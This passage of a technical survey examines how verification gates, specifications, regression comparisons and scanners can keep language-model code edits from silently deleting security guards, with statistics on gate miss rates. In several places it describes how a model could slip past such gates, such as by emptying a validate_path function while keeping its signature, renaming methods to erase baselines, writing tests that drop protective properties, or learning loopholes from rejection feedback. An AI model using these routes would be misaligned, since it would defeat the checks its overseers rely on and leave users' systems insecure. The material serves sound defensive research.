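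For *Silent Bugs Matter* (2023), Xu, Lu and colleagues reviewed 4,827 bug reports and kernel patches and found 122 security bugs introduced by compilers that were following the language rules. In 60 of them, the compiler had removed security-related code. Linux developers replaced one memory wipe with a function that the compiler was supposed to leave alone, then had to patch that function twice, once because of GCC and once because of Clang.

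A language model asked to speed up the password function might delete the wipe for the same reason, and a verifier that compared only return values would accept the edit. The specification would have to require that no memory used by the function still holds the password when it returns. Checking the source code would not establish this, since the compiler might remove the wipe later.

### Counting the deletions that a verifier rejects

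A team can measure specification coverage by deleting each guard in turn and running the verifier:

coverage = deletions rejected ÷ deletions tried.

The verifier must first accept the intact program. Otherwise, rejecting a version with a check deleted doesn't show that the deletion caused the violation. Suppose the download service has four guards: the strengthened guard A, guard B, a sign-in check and a handler that logs refused requests. Suppose also that no link inside the root leads outside it. Each row of the table adds a property to those in the rows above.

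| Property added | Deletions rejected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No file from outside the root | None | 0 of 4 |
| No file for a user who has not signed in | Sign-in check | 1 of 4 |
| A log entry for every refused request | Sign-in check, log handler | 2 of 4 |
| No file from outside the root, even with guard A or B disabled | All | 4 of 4 |

Deleting guard A or guard B alone doesn't violate the first property, because the remaining guard still stops every escape. Only the last property makes either deletion a violation.

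Full coverage means only that the specification protects the guards that already exist. If the service never limited the number of requests, the missing limit doesn't lower the score, because there is no limit to delete.

*Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (Hill, 2026) reports this kind of test on a program that checks packages of evidence before they enter a public registry. The program had 112 statements that could refuse a package, and Hill could delete 75 of them, one at a time, without any test failing, so coverage was 33%. A set of sixteen corrupted packages, written to show that the program could refuse bad input, caught ten of the deletions.

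Hill then wrote tests for four known defects, which barely helped. The total number of deletions had grown to 119, and the tests now caught 39 of them. Testing the individual refusals raised that to 112. Hill acknowledges that part of this gain follows from the method, because a test written for a refusal will normally fail when someone deletes that refusal. Such a test also shows only that the refusal works on one input.

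Hill's method is a form of mutation testing, in which a tool makes small deliberate changes to a program and counts how many the tests detect. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applies the same idea to formal specifications in Dafny, a language that checks programs against written contracts. One example is a program that returns the elements common to two arrays. Deleting the block that collects those elements made the program always return an empty list, but it still passed verification. The contract required every returned element to be in both arrays, but it did not require the program to return every shared element.

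Amaral and colleagues tested the method on 118,458 changed versions of 794 programs. They examined by hand 284 of the versions that still passed verification, and identified five weak specifications in real-world code. A changed program that still passes is a reason to check the specification, but the specification may not be at fault, because the program may behave exactly like the original. Guards complicate this further, because deleting guard A changes the function's behaviour but φ still holds.

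*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to security, involving IronFleet, a formally verified distributed system that recognises repeated requests and handles each one only once. Researchers disabled that protection with a small patch, and the system still passed verification because the specification did not require the protection.

Silva and colleagues also built a tool that proves whether a contract is weak. It searches for a second program that meets the same contract and an input on which the two programs give different results. One contract required only that the number of rungs to add to a ladder be at least zero, so a program that always returned 0 passed, even though the original program returned 462 for one ladder. Of 3,910 contracts from two collections, 3,323 were weak. In one group labelled strong in the benchmark, 70.2% were weak.

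A contract is strong in this sense if it permits exactly one result for each input. This is too strict for most gates because it would block any edit that changed a result. A security specification needs such precision mainly for requests that the program must refuse, where it should permit only refusal. Even a strong contract would not stop an edit from removing the code that wipes the password from memory, because the contract covers only returned values and declared changes to the program's state, not data left in memory.

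Other tools apply mutation testing directly to security checks. *SuMo* (2021) alters modifiers in smart contracts, which are blockchain programs. Developers often use modifiers for access control, so omitting one can skip a check. Certora's *Using Gambit with the Prover* documents a setting that changes the "require" statements in such contracts to test formal rules. Researchers have also tested scanners by planting flaws in code. In *μSE*, Ami, Kafle and colleagues (2021) found 25 previously undocumented flaws in tools that detect data leaks in Android apps. *Why Crypto-detectors Fail* (2021) evaluates tools that detect misused encryption.

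In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) used a language model to plant privacy faults that no existing test caught, and then to write tests that did. They produced 571 tests for 10,795 classes. They would have discarded 277 of these tests if they had judged them only by whether they ran new lines of code. High line coverage is therefore poor evidence that tests would detect a missing guard. Engineers who reviewed the tests accepted 73% but considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

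### Secrets and pairs of runs

Some deletions cause harm that no single run can reveal. For instance, the original download function's error messages let an outsider learn which files exist elsewhere on the server. Strengthening guard A closes this leak for absolute paths, because it refuses them before the program looks at the disk. Without guard A, a request for "/etc/backup.key" would again produce different errors depending on whether the file existed. Guard A is therefore needed for secrecy, even though it is redundant for φ.

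To state secrecy, divide the input into a secret part and a public part c. The program keeps the secret if

output(P, a, c) = output(P, b, c) for all secrets a and b and every public input c.

Here the secret is which files exist outside the root, and c is the requested name. A counterexample consists of two servers with different files outside the root and one requested name to which they respond differently. Requirements that relate several runs are called hyperproperties. A set of acceptable runs cannot express them, so Jha and Seshia define a specification as a set of acceptable programs.

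A verifier can check secrecy by analysing two copies of the program side by side, with a different secret in each. Silva and colleagues' test for strong contracts similarly compares two calls to the same method, but it gives both calls the same input.

Deng and Namjoshi (2016), in *Securing A Compiler Transformation*, define security by comparing two versions of a program. They call (a, b, c) a leaky triple if an observer can distinguish secrets a and b when the public input is c. An edit is secure if it adds no leaky triples, though it may leave existing ones in place.

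Checking whether an edit adds a leak is much harder than checking ordinary correctness. When a compiler deletes an assignment that nothing reads, a tool can confirm in polynomial time that the program's output is unchanged. Deng and Namjoshi prove that no procedure can always decide whether the deletion adds a leak. Suppose the old version of a program runs R, which can be any program with no inputs or outputs, then copies a secret into a variable and clears the variable. The new version omits the clearing. It leaves the secret in the variable if R halts, but neither version touches the secret if R runs forever. Deciding whether the edit is secure would therefore decide whether R halts. For programs with finitely many states, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete, so it probably has no efficient general solution.

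The algorithm tracks which variables might contain secrets and deletes an assignment only when it can show that the deletion is safe. It therefore accepts some false alarms, keeping some assignments that it could have removed.

Comparing leaky triples can miss a change that makes a secret much easier to read. Deng and Namjoshi's definition would accept replacing a scrambled form of a card number with the number itself if every card had a different scrambled form, because an observer could already tell any two cards apart. It would reject a change from showing the last four digits to showing all of them, because two different cards with the same last four digits look identical in the old version and different in the new one. Deng and Namjoshi incorrectly say that their definition would accept this second change.

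Refinement does not solve the problem either. It preserves every requirement about individual inputs and results, but secrecy is a different kind of requirement. Suppose a specification allows a program to return any digit. A program that picks a digit at random reveals nothing about a secret digit. A program that always returns the secret digit is also a valid refinement, since each result is a permitted digit, but it reveals the secret.

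### Inferring the missing properties

Few projects have a full list of the properties their guards protect, so researchers have tried to infer these properties from code. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* (2026) describes such a system, CODE-AUGUR. Whenever its language model judges code secure, the model must add the condition it relied on to the source as an assertion. A fuzzer then generates large numbers of inputs to try to make the assertion fail. If the assertion does not fail, it stays in the code and can expose a later edit that breaks the condition.

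In the GPSD project, CODE-AUGUR inferred that the number of visible satellites must stay within the size of an array. The maintainers responded to an overflow by adding a limit in one function, but the assertion showed that about ten other parts of the program could still exceed the array's size. Most of the properties the system infers are local ones like this, such as limits on numbers and array sizes, and together they do not amount to a guarantee about the whole program.

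Inferred properties also tend to omit a lot. In *POSTCONDBENCH*, Zhang and Zhai (2026) asked five models to write postconditions for 420 methods from real projects. They counted a set of postconditions as complete if the correct code satisfied it and every faulty variant of the method violated it. GPT-5 achieved this for at most 17% of the Python methods and 43% of the Java ones. Newer models may do better. Correct postconditions are much easier to write than complete ones. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of the postcondition "true", which never raises a false alarm because it never rejects anything.

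Amaral and colleagues describe another approach, a tool called IronSpec that strengthens an existing specification and tests whether the code still satisfies it. If so, the code may provide a protection that the original specification omits. IronSpec found two faulty specifications among 14 methods this way.

All these methods risk turning existing flaws into requirements. Suppose a tool analyzes a version of the download function that has only the original guard A. It might infer that any name without ".." returns the file at the resulting path. This accurately describes the code, so a fuzzer would find no counterexample. If a later edit added guard B, "/etc/passwd" would no longer return a file, and the gate would reject the security fix. The tests in Zhang and Zhai's benchmark would not reveal this mistake, because they treat the existing code as correct.

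A gate could avoid blocking this fix by recording only what the program refuses and requiring later versions to refuse at least those requests. This rule would also preserve the needless refusal of "minutes..txt", and it could not supply a guard that nobody had written. Chen and colleagues' gate cannot supply a missing guard either, because it finds the code elements it protects in the current program. A sensible compromise is to enforce inferred refusals immediately, let a person lift the mistaken ones, and require a person's approval before any inferred property can guarantee access.

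## Can the verifier compare each edit with the version before it?

A verifier can compare each edit with the version before it, which helps when nobody has written a full specification. If the old download function refused a request and the new one returns a file for the same request, the verifier can reject the edit even if no document lists the forbidden folders. These comparisons protect a long chain of edits only if each one proves that the new version is safe on every input the old version handled safely. Even then, any flaw in the first version can remain.

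### The old version as a specification

*Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (Sayedoff and Strichman, 2022) describes regression verification as checking a program against an older version of itself instead of against written requirements. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding equivalence, but proving two versions equivalent is often easier than proving a program correct, because most of the code is the same in both versions.

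Their tool, RVT, starts with the functions that call no others. Once it has proved two versions of a function equivalent, it replaces calls to either version with the same unknown function, so it never has to analyse the bodies again. RVT treats loops as recursive functions and tries to match the recursive calls in the two versions. The matching can fail for harmless edits. If one version adds up an array from the front and the other from the back, the calls never match, although the totals are equal.

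Gates that compare scanner counts also use the old version as a baseline, but they compare only what the scanner's rules report.

### What has to stay the same?

Let f₁(x) and f₂(x) be the sets of possible results of the old and new versions on input x. A set is empty if the program never finishes. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, define three kinds of equivalence:

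- Full equivalence: f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every x.
- Partial equivalence: f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every x on which the old version finishes.
- Conditional equivalence: f₁(x) = f₂(x) for every x on which the old version satisfies a chosen property φ.

Sayedoff and Strichman use a weaker form of partial equivalence, which requires agreement only where both versions finish.

Differential assertion checking, the method of Lahiri and colleagues, does not require equal results. Each version contains assertions and a flag, ok, that becomes false if an assertion fails. The verifier runs both versions on the same input and checks that

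ok₁ ⇒ ok₂,

so an input that passed in the old version must pass in the new one. In the download function, the assertion could require the resolved path to be inside the root just before the program opens the file.

The table applies these comparisons to three edits. In it, all errors count as the same result, a refusal, and φ is the property that no call returns a file from outside the root.

| Comparison | Delete guard B | Delete guard A, keep guard B | Add guard B to a version with only guard A |
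|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial equivalence | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Conditional equivalence | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
| Differential assertion checking | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

Every method rejects the deletion of guard B, because the function used to refuse "/etc/passwd" and now returns a file. Full and partial equivalence also reject the security fix in the last column, because it changes the result of the same request. Conditional equivalence accepts the fix because the old version violated φ on that request. It still rejects the deletion of guard A, because the function used to refuse "minutes..txt" and now returns it.

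These verdicts depend on how the verifier treats errors, because guard B refuses a request by raising one. If the verifier models an error as a run that never finishes, partial equivalence and differential assertion checking place no constraint on what happens with "/etc/passwd", so they accept the deletion of guard B.

### Comparing without defining what is safe

Lahiri and colleagues show that two versions of a program can be compared with little information about the program. In their example, a function copies text into a buffer of limited size. The old version reads the next character before checking whether it has reached the limit, and the new version checks the limit first. Proving that the new version uses memory safely would require the size of each buffer, a precondition relating those sizes, and a loop invariant.

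The comparison needs none of these. Before each use of a pointer p, the verifier inserts the assertion Valid(p), but it never defines Valid. The proof has to work whatever Valid means, so it establishes that the new version accesses only memory that the old one also accesses. The comparison fails in the opposite direction because, when the size is 0, the old version reads the first character and the new one reads nothing.

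The same method would work for the download function, with the assertion Valid(path) just before the program opens a file. Deleting guard B would fail the comparison, because the new version opens /etc/passwd for a request that previously opened nothing. Nobody would have to specify where the root is. But deleting guard A would fail too, and so would any new feature that opens more files.

Lahiri and colleagues used this method to verify seven small fixes, including patches for buffer overflows in Apache and Sendmail code. Only one needed an extra hand-written condition. They also checked 127 versions of seven C programs for null-pointer errors. Checking each version alone produced warnings for 110 of them, and comparing each with an earlier version reduced that to 50. That test covered only two passes through each loop, so the absence of a warning was not a full proof.

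*Verification Modulo Versions* (Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues, 2014) applied a similar idea to larger C# projects. Its analyser works out what must be true whenever the old version runs without an error, such as a library call returning a positive number. It then assumes the same when it checks the new version. In three projects from the ActorFx framework, this reduced warnings from 826 to 226.

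In another codebase, Logozzo and colleagues counted some assertions as verified although an edit had deleted them. That may be acceptable in a tool for reducing warnings, but it would be dangerous in a gate if the language model could edit the assertions.

### Comparing through a contract

Comparing whole programs is expensive, so Charalambous and colleagues compare one function at a time and use a contract to represent the old version. In their example, a function called shrink reduces the size of a box. The old version subtracts 2 from the width but forgets the height, and the new version subtracts 2 from both. Its caller, usable_width, reads only the width. The comparison has four steps:

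1. A language model proposes a contract for the old function. Here, the contract states that the resulting width is the original width minus 2. It allows the function to change the height but does not specify the new value.
2. The verifier, a model checker called ESBMC, tests whether the old function obeys the contract. If it does not, the model receives the counterexample and proposes another contract.
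3. The verifier replaces the old function with the contract, which now stands for every result it permits.
4. The verifier runs the new function on the same input and checks that its result agrees with the permitted results on everything the caller observes.

The edit passes because the widths agree. A comparison of the whole box would have rejected it for correcting the height.

To state the soundness theorem, let C(x) be the set of results the contract permits on input x, and let S be the set of inputs on which the old version satisfies φ. Write a ≈ b when results a and b agree on everything callers observe. Suppose that

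f₁(x) ⊆ C(x) for every x, and

a ≈ b for every x in S, every a in C(x) and every b in f₂(x).

Then a ≈ b for every x in S, every a in f₁(x) and every b in f₂(x). This holds because the contract permits every result of the old function, and the second condition covers every result the contract permits. If the model proposes a contract that is too loose, the verifier may raise a false alarm, but it cannot produce a false proof.

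The theorem assumes that the verifier is sound and that its check catches every change to memory outside the contract's list, even when two pointers refer to the same place. It covers only inputs on which both versions finish.

Charalambous and colleagues tested the comparison on EqBench-C, a benchmark of 272 pairs of C programs. Without contracts, their tool decided 70 pairs and never declared two different programs equivalent. It raised 14 false alarms according to the benchmark's labels, but the researchers found nine pairs labelled equivalent that actually behave differently.

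Contracts raised the number of decided pairs to between 102 and 106, depending on the model. The benchmark counts one of these decisions, made with a contract from Qwen3.6-27B, as a miss. The two programs in that pair are not fully equivalent, but they agree whenever the old one finishes, which is all the method guarantees.

Contracts are less useful for a gate than the higher totals suggest. They added 7 to 11 correct decisions, all on pairs of programs that really differed, and 24 to 26 false alarms. A gate already rejects edits it cannot decide, so in this test contracts would not have helped it accept any more of the pairs labelled equivalent.

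### Asking the model to prove equivalence

Some edits, such as those meant only to make a program faster, should not change its behaviour. A gate could require the model to submit an equivalence proof with each of these edits. Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, tested five models on 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small, unfamiliar languages. The checker accepted 56.4% of the first attempts and about 80% after feedback. The two strongest models, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, exceeded 97% with feedback.

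The proofs must also show that both programs finish on the same inputs, which the contract method does not show. But the models could leave steps unproved for a solver to check, and those checks were bounded, so an accepted proof may not cover every possible run.

The experiment also shows why the gate needs an independent checker. Wang and colleagues asked the models to judge individual claims, and the models accepted 27 of the 411 that the solver had refuted. In another test, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged two versions of a graphics program equivalent, but its explanation relied on a claim that is false in an ordinary run.

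### When do comparisons add up along a chain?

Let S(P) be the set of inputs on which program P never violates φ. For every accepted edit, the gate must prove that

S(Pᵢ) ⊆ S(Pᵢ₊₁).

It follows that S(P₀) ⊆ S(Pₙ), however long the chain is. Proving that the outputs agree is not enough. Suppose φ now forbids the program to open any file outside the root, and consider three versions of the download function:

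- P0: guard B runs before the program opens the file.
- P1: guard B runs after the program has read the file but before it returns the contents.
- P2: guard B is gone.

P0 and P1 both refuse "/etc/passwd", so a comparison of outputs accepts the first edit, although P1 reads the file before refusing. Conditional equivalence then accepts the second edit. P1 already violates φ on that request, so P2 may do anything with it, including return the password file. If the gate had also required P1 to be safe wherever P0 was safe, it would have rejected the first edit.

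Charalambous and colleagues' theorem shows only that observed outputs agree. Their tool also treats new memory errors as regressions, even when the returned values are unchanged. However, a rule about which files the program may open would need a separate check.

Programs that never finish can break the chain in another way. Suppose an edit replaces guard B with a loop that climbs through the parent folders until it reaches the root:

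```python
parent = path
while parent != ROOT:
    parent = os.path.dirname(parent)
```

For "/etc/passwd", the loop reaches "/", whose parent is also "/", and runs forever. A later edit fixes the hang by making the loop stop at "/" as well, but the program then opens the password file. If the verifier compares only inputs on which both versions finish, it accepts both edits, because the version that hangs is part of each comparison and "/etc/passwd" is therefore excluded from both.

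Differential assertion checking also does not check whether the new version finishes on every input where the old one did, as Lahiri and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest checking this with mutual summaries, a form of contract that Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues developed for comparing two programs.

A different definition of a regression prevents the leak. *Incorporating Data Dependencies and Properties in Difference Verification with Conditions (Technical Report)* (Jakobs and Pollandt, 2023) defines a regression as a run of the new version that violates the property on an input that caused no violation in the old version. If the old version hangs on "/etc/passwd", it never returns the file, so an edit that makes the program return it introduces a regression. The method also saves work by skipping paths on which it can establish that the edit introduced no violation.

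Changes in what callers observe can also break the chain. In the box example, the gate never checks the height because no caller reads it, so an edit that set the height incorrectly would pass. If a later edit added a caller that relied on the height, the gate would compare that edit with a version that already had the error.

Relative correctness, which compares competence domains, also protects against hangs, because an input counts only if the program finishes with a correct result. But it can block a repair split across several edits. Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili (2016), in *Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement*, describe a program that should add the array elements from a[1] to a[N] but adds those from a[0] to a[N−1]. Changing only the start or only the end of this range makes the program fail on some arrays it used to handle correctly, so the gate has to check both changes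 as one edit. With guards, ordering the edits correctly often solves this problem. For example, a team moving a check to another function can add the new check before removing the old one.

If the gate accepts a version that leaks a file, later comparisons will treat the leak as existing behaviour. The gate can reduce this risk by also comparing each edit with the last version a person reviewed.

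Another option is to prove φ again for every version. He, Yu and Cai (2018) did this for 534 revisions of 89 Linux device drivers in *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR*. They saved 31.4% of the verification time by reusing summaries of what each procedure does. A later proof can catch a violation that an earlier check missed, but someone has to write φ first.

### What comparison leaves out

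New features have no old version to use as a baseline. In one Microsoft project that Logozzo and colleagues analysed, 154 new methods accounted for 408 of the 682 warnings in the updated code. Their tool also treats a renamed method as new, so a model could remove a method's baseline just by renaming it.

Comparing whole services can help. Suppose a model adds a preview function that opens files without guard B. The old service would have rejected every preview request, so comparing complete responses would flag every successful preview, including harmless ones. Someone would therefore have to state which previews the new feature should allow.

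Sayedoff and Strichman acknowledge that flaws in the first version can also survive. If the chain starts with only guard A, every later version may still return "/etc/passwd" without failing a comparison.

A comparison can also miss harmful changes outside the results it checks. The contract-based tool checks returned values and changes made through pointer parameters, so it would not detect that an edit had deleted a security log entry. A comparison that checks only for safety violations would accept an edit that made the download function hang on every request.

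Intended changes to security rules cause the opposite problem. If a team adds /srv/shared as a second permitted folder, a verifier that compares the edit with the old version reports the new access as a regression. Lahiri and colleagues found that separating intended changes from unintended ones was the hardest part of showing differences to users.

*VART* (2017) describes a tool that handles this by inferring properties from the old version and dropping any that the tests for the change violate. This would be risky if the language model wrote those tests, because it could delete guard B and add a test that expected "/etc/passwd" to return a file. The tool would then drop the property that should have blocked the edit.

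A safer approach is to show a person which properties the edit would remove. The tool in *Specification Inference for Evolving Systems* (2023) infers assertions for both versions and lists those that hold only in the old one. If it had inferred that every returned file was inside the root, that assertion would appear on the list after guard B was deleted. The gate could then block the edit until someone approved it, but it would miss the loss of any property the tool had not inferred. This review is easier for access-control policies, because tools can compare their permissions directly.

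## How well do gates built from scanners, tests and pattern locks work?

Gates built from scanners, tests and pattern locks stop many harmful edits, but each check can miss some, so they cannot guarantee that a long chain of edits stays secure. The most fully described example is SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, from Chen and colleagues. With this gate, 2.1% of ten-edit chains ended with more missing or weakened defences than they started with, compared with 12.5% without a gate. Even 2.1% per ten edits adds up to a large risk over hundreds of edits, and the experiment was too small to measure the rate precisely.

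### How SCAFFOLD-CEGIS chooses what to protect

Before each edit, the system searches the current program for defences and records them as anchors, which are pieces of code or rules that the next version must keep. It finds them in four ways:

- By name: it looks for functions called validate_*, sanitize_* or auth*, and records their names, parameters and return types.
- By data flow: it starts at sensitive operations, such as opening a file or running a database query, and traces the calls back towards the user's input. A function on that route can become an anchor if it contains a branch or raises an error, and if its parameters are linked to those of the sensitive operation. This finds guards with unusual names, such as isSafePath.
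- By code pattern: it looks for typical defensive lines, such as "raise PermissionError".
- By type of task: it applies stock rules, for example that every database query must be parameterised.

An anchor that includes more code blocks more harmful edits, but also more harmless ones. In the download function, both guards contain the line "raise PermissionError". If the anchor is only that line, a model can delete guard B and the gate will still find the line in guard A. If the anchor also includes guard B's condition, the gate blocks both the deletion and the swap of commonpath for commonprefix, but it also rejects harmless changes such as renaming a variable in the condition.

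Anchors based on names have a similar weakness. Suppose the team had put guard B in a separate function called validate_path, and a model rewrote it like this:

```python
def validate_path(path):
    return True
```

The name, parameters and return type are unchanged, so the anchor is intact, but the function now approves every path. The gate will catch this only if another check fails, such as a test that requests "/etc/passwd".

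### Four checks, then retry or roll back

The model receives the task, the anchors and any lessons from earlier failures, and proposes an edit. The gate then runs the tests and the scanner, measures the size of the change and looks for the anchors.

If a critical anchor is missing, the gate rejects the edit at once and keeps the old version. If a high-priority anchor is missing or a test fails, the model tries again until it runs out of retries. A missing lower-priority anchor produces only a warning, so the edit can still pass. The paper describes separate limits on added and deleted lines, but its pseudocode compares only the total length of the two programs, so replacing 100 lines with 100 different ones would count as no change.

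Critical and high-priority anchors never expire. The others expire after ten or five edits, depending on their priority, but the count restarts whenever the gate finds the code still in place. If a low-priority defence goes missing, the gate therefore warns about it for a few edits and then stops.

A model that needs to restructure a guard can request to move the guard's anchor to the new code. The gate should allow the move only if the new code enforces the same rule, covers the same cases and keeps the same interface. Moving a critical anchor also requires evidence of equivalence or a further security review.

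The system records what went wrong after each rejection and turns repeated failures into advice, such as "avoid deleting functions whose names contain validate". A model could follow this advice and still remove the validation by keeping the function but emptying it. If edits repeatedly violate an anchor and the gate eventually accepts the change, the system lowers the anchor's priority or turns it into a warning. This reduces false alarms, but repeated attempts to remove a guard can also weaken its protection.

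### What the comparison shows

Chen and colleagues compared the full system with six alternatives, using GPT-5-Nano for the edits. The table's second column gives the share of chains that ended with more serious scanner findings than they started with. The third gives the share that ended with more latent defects, such as missing checks that trigger no scanner rule.

| Method | More scanner findings | More latent defects | Lines changed |
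|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Self-criticism and rewriting | 11.5% | 10.4% | 91,086 |
| Scanner gate | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Test gate | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Test and scanner gate | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The zeros in the second column are guaranteed because these gates reject any edit that raises the number of serious findings, and the column is based on that same number. The "100% safety monotonicity" that the paper reports for the full system is guaranteed for the same reason.

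The net change in latent defects is a more useful measure, but it depends on the judgement of another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reviewed the first and last versions of each program. Chen and colleagues confirmed three examples by hand but did not report the reviewer's error rate. Because the measure is a net count, a new guard can also hide the loss of an existing one.

A scanner gate reportedly raises latent degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%. If each rate is based on 96 chains, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 12% of the time, so the evidence for this effect is weak. The fall from 12.5% to 2.1% would be much harder to attribute to chance (p ≈ 0.01).

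But the latent rates may be based on only 48 chains. All seven rates are multiples of 1/48, which would require every count to be even if there were 96 chains. If there were 48, the full system had one bad chain and the ungated model had six, a difference that could well be chance (p ≈ 0.11). The full system would still clearly beat the scanner gate, which had ten (p ≈ 0.008). These calculations treat the chains as independent, although several start from the same program, so the real uncertainty is larger.

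Chen and colleagues' figures do not support their suggestion that the scanner gate backfires because the model treats a clean scan as proof of safety and attempts larger rewrites. The model changed slightly fewer lines with the scanner gate than with no gate, and the test gate had the highest latent rate despite far fewer changes.

### Which parts of the system matter?

A second experiment removed parts of the system in turn.

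| Setting | Tasks completed | Edits rejected | Successful retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors as advice, no gate | 100% | 0% | n/a |
| Gate without anchors | 72.38% | 41.67% | 20.83% |
| Gate with anchors, no lessons | 66.19% | 52.08% | 23.19% |
| Full system | 77.14% | 38.94% | 52.71% |

Adding anchors to the gate led to more rejections and fewer completed tasks. Recording lessons from failures more than made up for the lost completions, because more than half of the retries then succeeded. The completion rates match fractions of 210 edits. With a sample of that size, the gain from the lessons (139 to 162 completed tasks) is probably real, but the full system's lead over a gate without anchors (162 to 152) could be due to chance.

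This experiment's results do not include latent defects, so they cannot show that the anchors caused the fall to 2.1%. The lessons or the limit on changed lines may also have contributed. Fewer accepted edits can explain only a small part of the fall. If latent degradation fell in proportion to completed tasks, the ungated rate of 12.5% would drop to about 9.6%.

### Why retrying cannot make up for misses

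Let p be the chance that a proposed edit is good, and let f be the miss rate, the chance that the gate accepts a bad one. If good edits always pass, the share of accepted edits that are good is

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.5 and f = 0.2, the share is 83%. If the model's chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, retrying cannot raise that share. Retrying until an edit passes does raise the chance of accepting a bad edit, from 10% with a single attempt to 17%.

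Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives a formula that also allows for false alarms. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both good and accepted, and s the chance that it is accepted at all. The chance of ending up with a good edit within N attempts is

a + (1 − s)a + ... + (1 − s)ᴺ⁻¹a = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

As N grows, this approaches a/s and never exceeds it.

The share of accepted edits that are good tends to fall as retries increase, because difficult tasks need more of them. Suppose the model's attempts are good 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest, and the gate accepts every good edit and 10% of bad ones. Of the edits accepted on the first attempt, 91% are good. If the model retries every task until an edit passes, 76% of the accepted edits are good.

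Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. They accepted the first solution that passed the original tests, then checked it with a much larger set. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even ignoring the compute used. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

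Stroebl and colleagues also found that weaker models wrote more wrong solutions that passed the tests. Some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried. The models are now old, but the limit on what retrying can achieve applies to any model whose verifier sometimes accepts wrong solutions.

Feedback can change a model's odds of passing the gate from one attempt to the next, as the lessons in SCAFFOLD-CEGIS are meant to do. It may teach the model to write better edits, or only to get past the gate. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic verifiers used to train language models and concludes that random verifier errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin the training. In one controlled experiment, a verifier wrongly rewarded any answer that contained the word "python",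 and the model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A gate does not retrain the model, but a model that sees the reasons for each rejection may find similar loopholes.

### How misses add up over a chain

If 2.1% of chains get worse in every ten edits, and no later edit repairs the damage, the share that has got worse is

1 − 0.979¹⁰ ≈ 19% after 100 edits, and

1 − 0.979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 88% after 1,000.

At a rate of 12.5% per ten edits, about 74% of chains without a gate would become less secure within 100 edits. The full system is a large improvement if its measured rate of one chain in 48 is right. But that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 11%, which would put the risk after 100 edits between about 0.5% and 69%.

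To keep the risk below 1% over 1,000 edits, a gate could let through at most one harmful edit in 100,000. To demonstrate that rate by testing, a team would have to examine about 300,000 edits without finding a harmful one. No realistic experiment could do this, so a certificate for a long chain of edits needs a proof that the verifier never misses a harmful one.

The rate may also change as a project matures. *NOVA* (2026) analyses AI systems that keep whatever their verifier accepts and build on it. As valid new results become rarer, even a small miss rate can lead the system to add more invalid results than valid ones. The same could happen in a code base where few useful improvements remain but the model keeps proposing edits.

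### How often do scanners miss?

The largest recent test, *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026), covers 20,000 versions of C and C++ code, half vulnerable and half repaired, from 1,116 open-source projects. It counted a version as flagged if a scanner reported anything in the files that the repair changed. The table gives the results for the newest release of each scanner in the study.

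| Scanner | Vulnerable versions flagged | Repaired versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

All three scanners flagged repaired code at least as often as vulnerable code. Even Semgrep's 46.5% overstates its success, because warnings about unrelated issues also count. One generic rule produced 63% of Semgrep's findings.

This test did not directly compare two versions of the same program, as a gate does, but one of its cases shows how such a comparison can fail. A repair to HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic, made it reject an empty Content-Length header. CodeQL's 2024 release gave the same overflow warning about a nearby line before and after the repair. An edit that removed the new check would therefore not have raised the number of warnings.

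Scans can also fail without an obvious sign. In 79% of the cases, Semgrep reported parsing problems or timeouts even though the run counted as a success. A gate should treat an incomplete scan as a failed check, since "no new findings" may mean only that the scanner skipped the code.

Smaller studies in other languages also found high miss rates. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), CodeQL found 34% of the AI-generated code samples that people had labelled vulnerable, and Semgrep found 54%. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that Semgrep's free edition found none of four known vulnerabilities in web plugins, whereas a language model found three. Better rules might have helped Semgrep, and four cases are too few to estimate a miss rate.

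### How often do tests and exploits miss?

Patching systems often check a repair by running the project's tests and replaying the exploit that revealed the flaw. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass these checks even though an attacker can still reach the flaw by another route.

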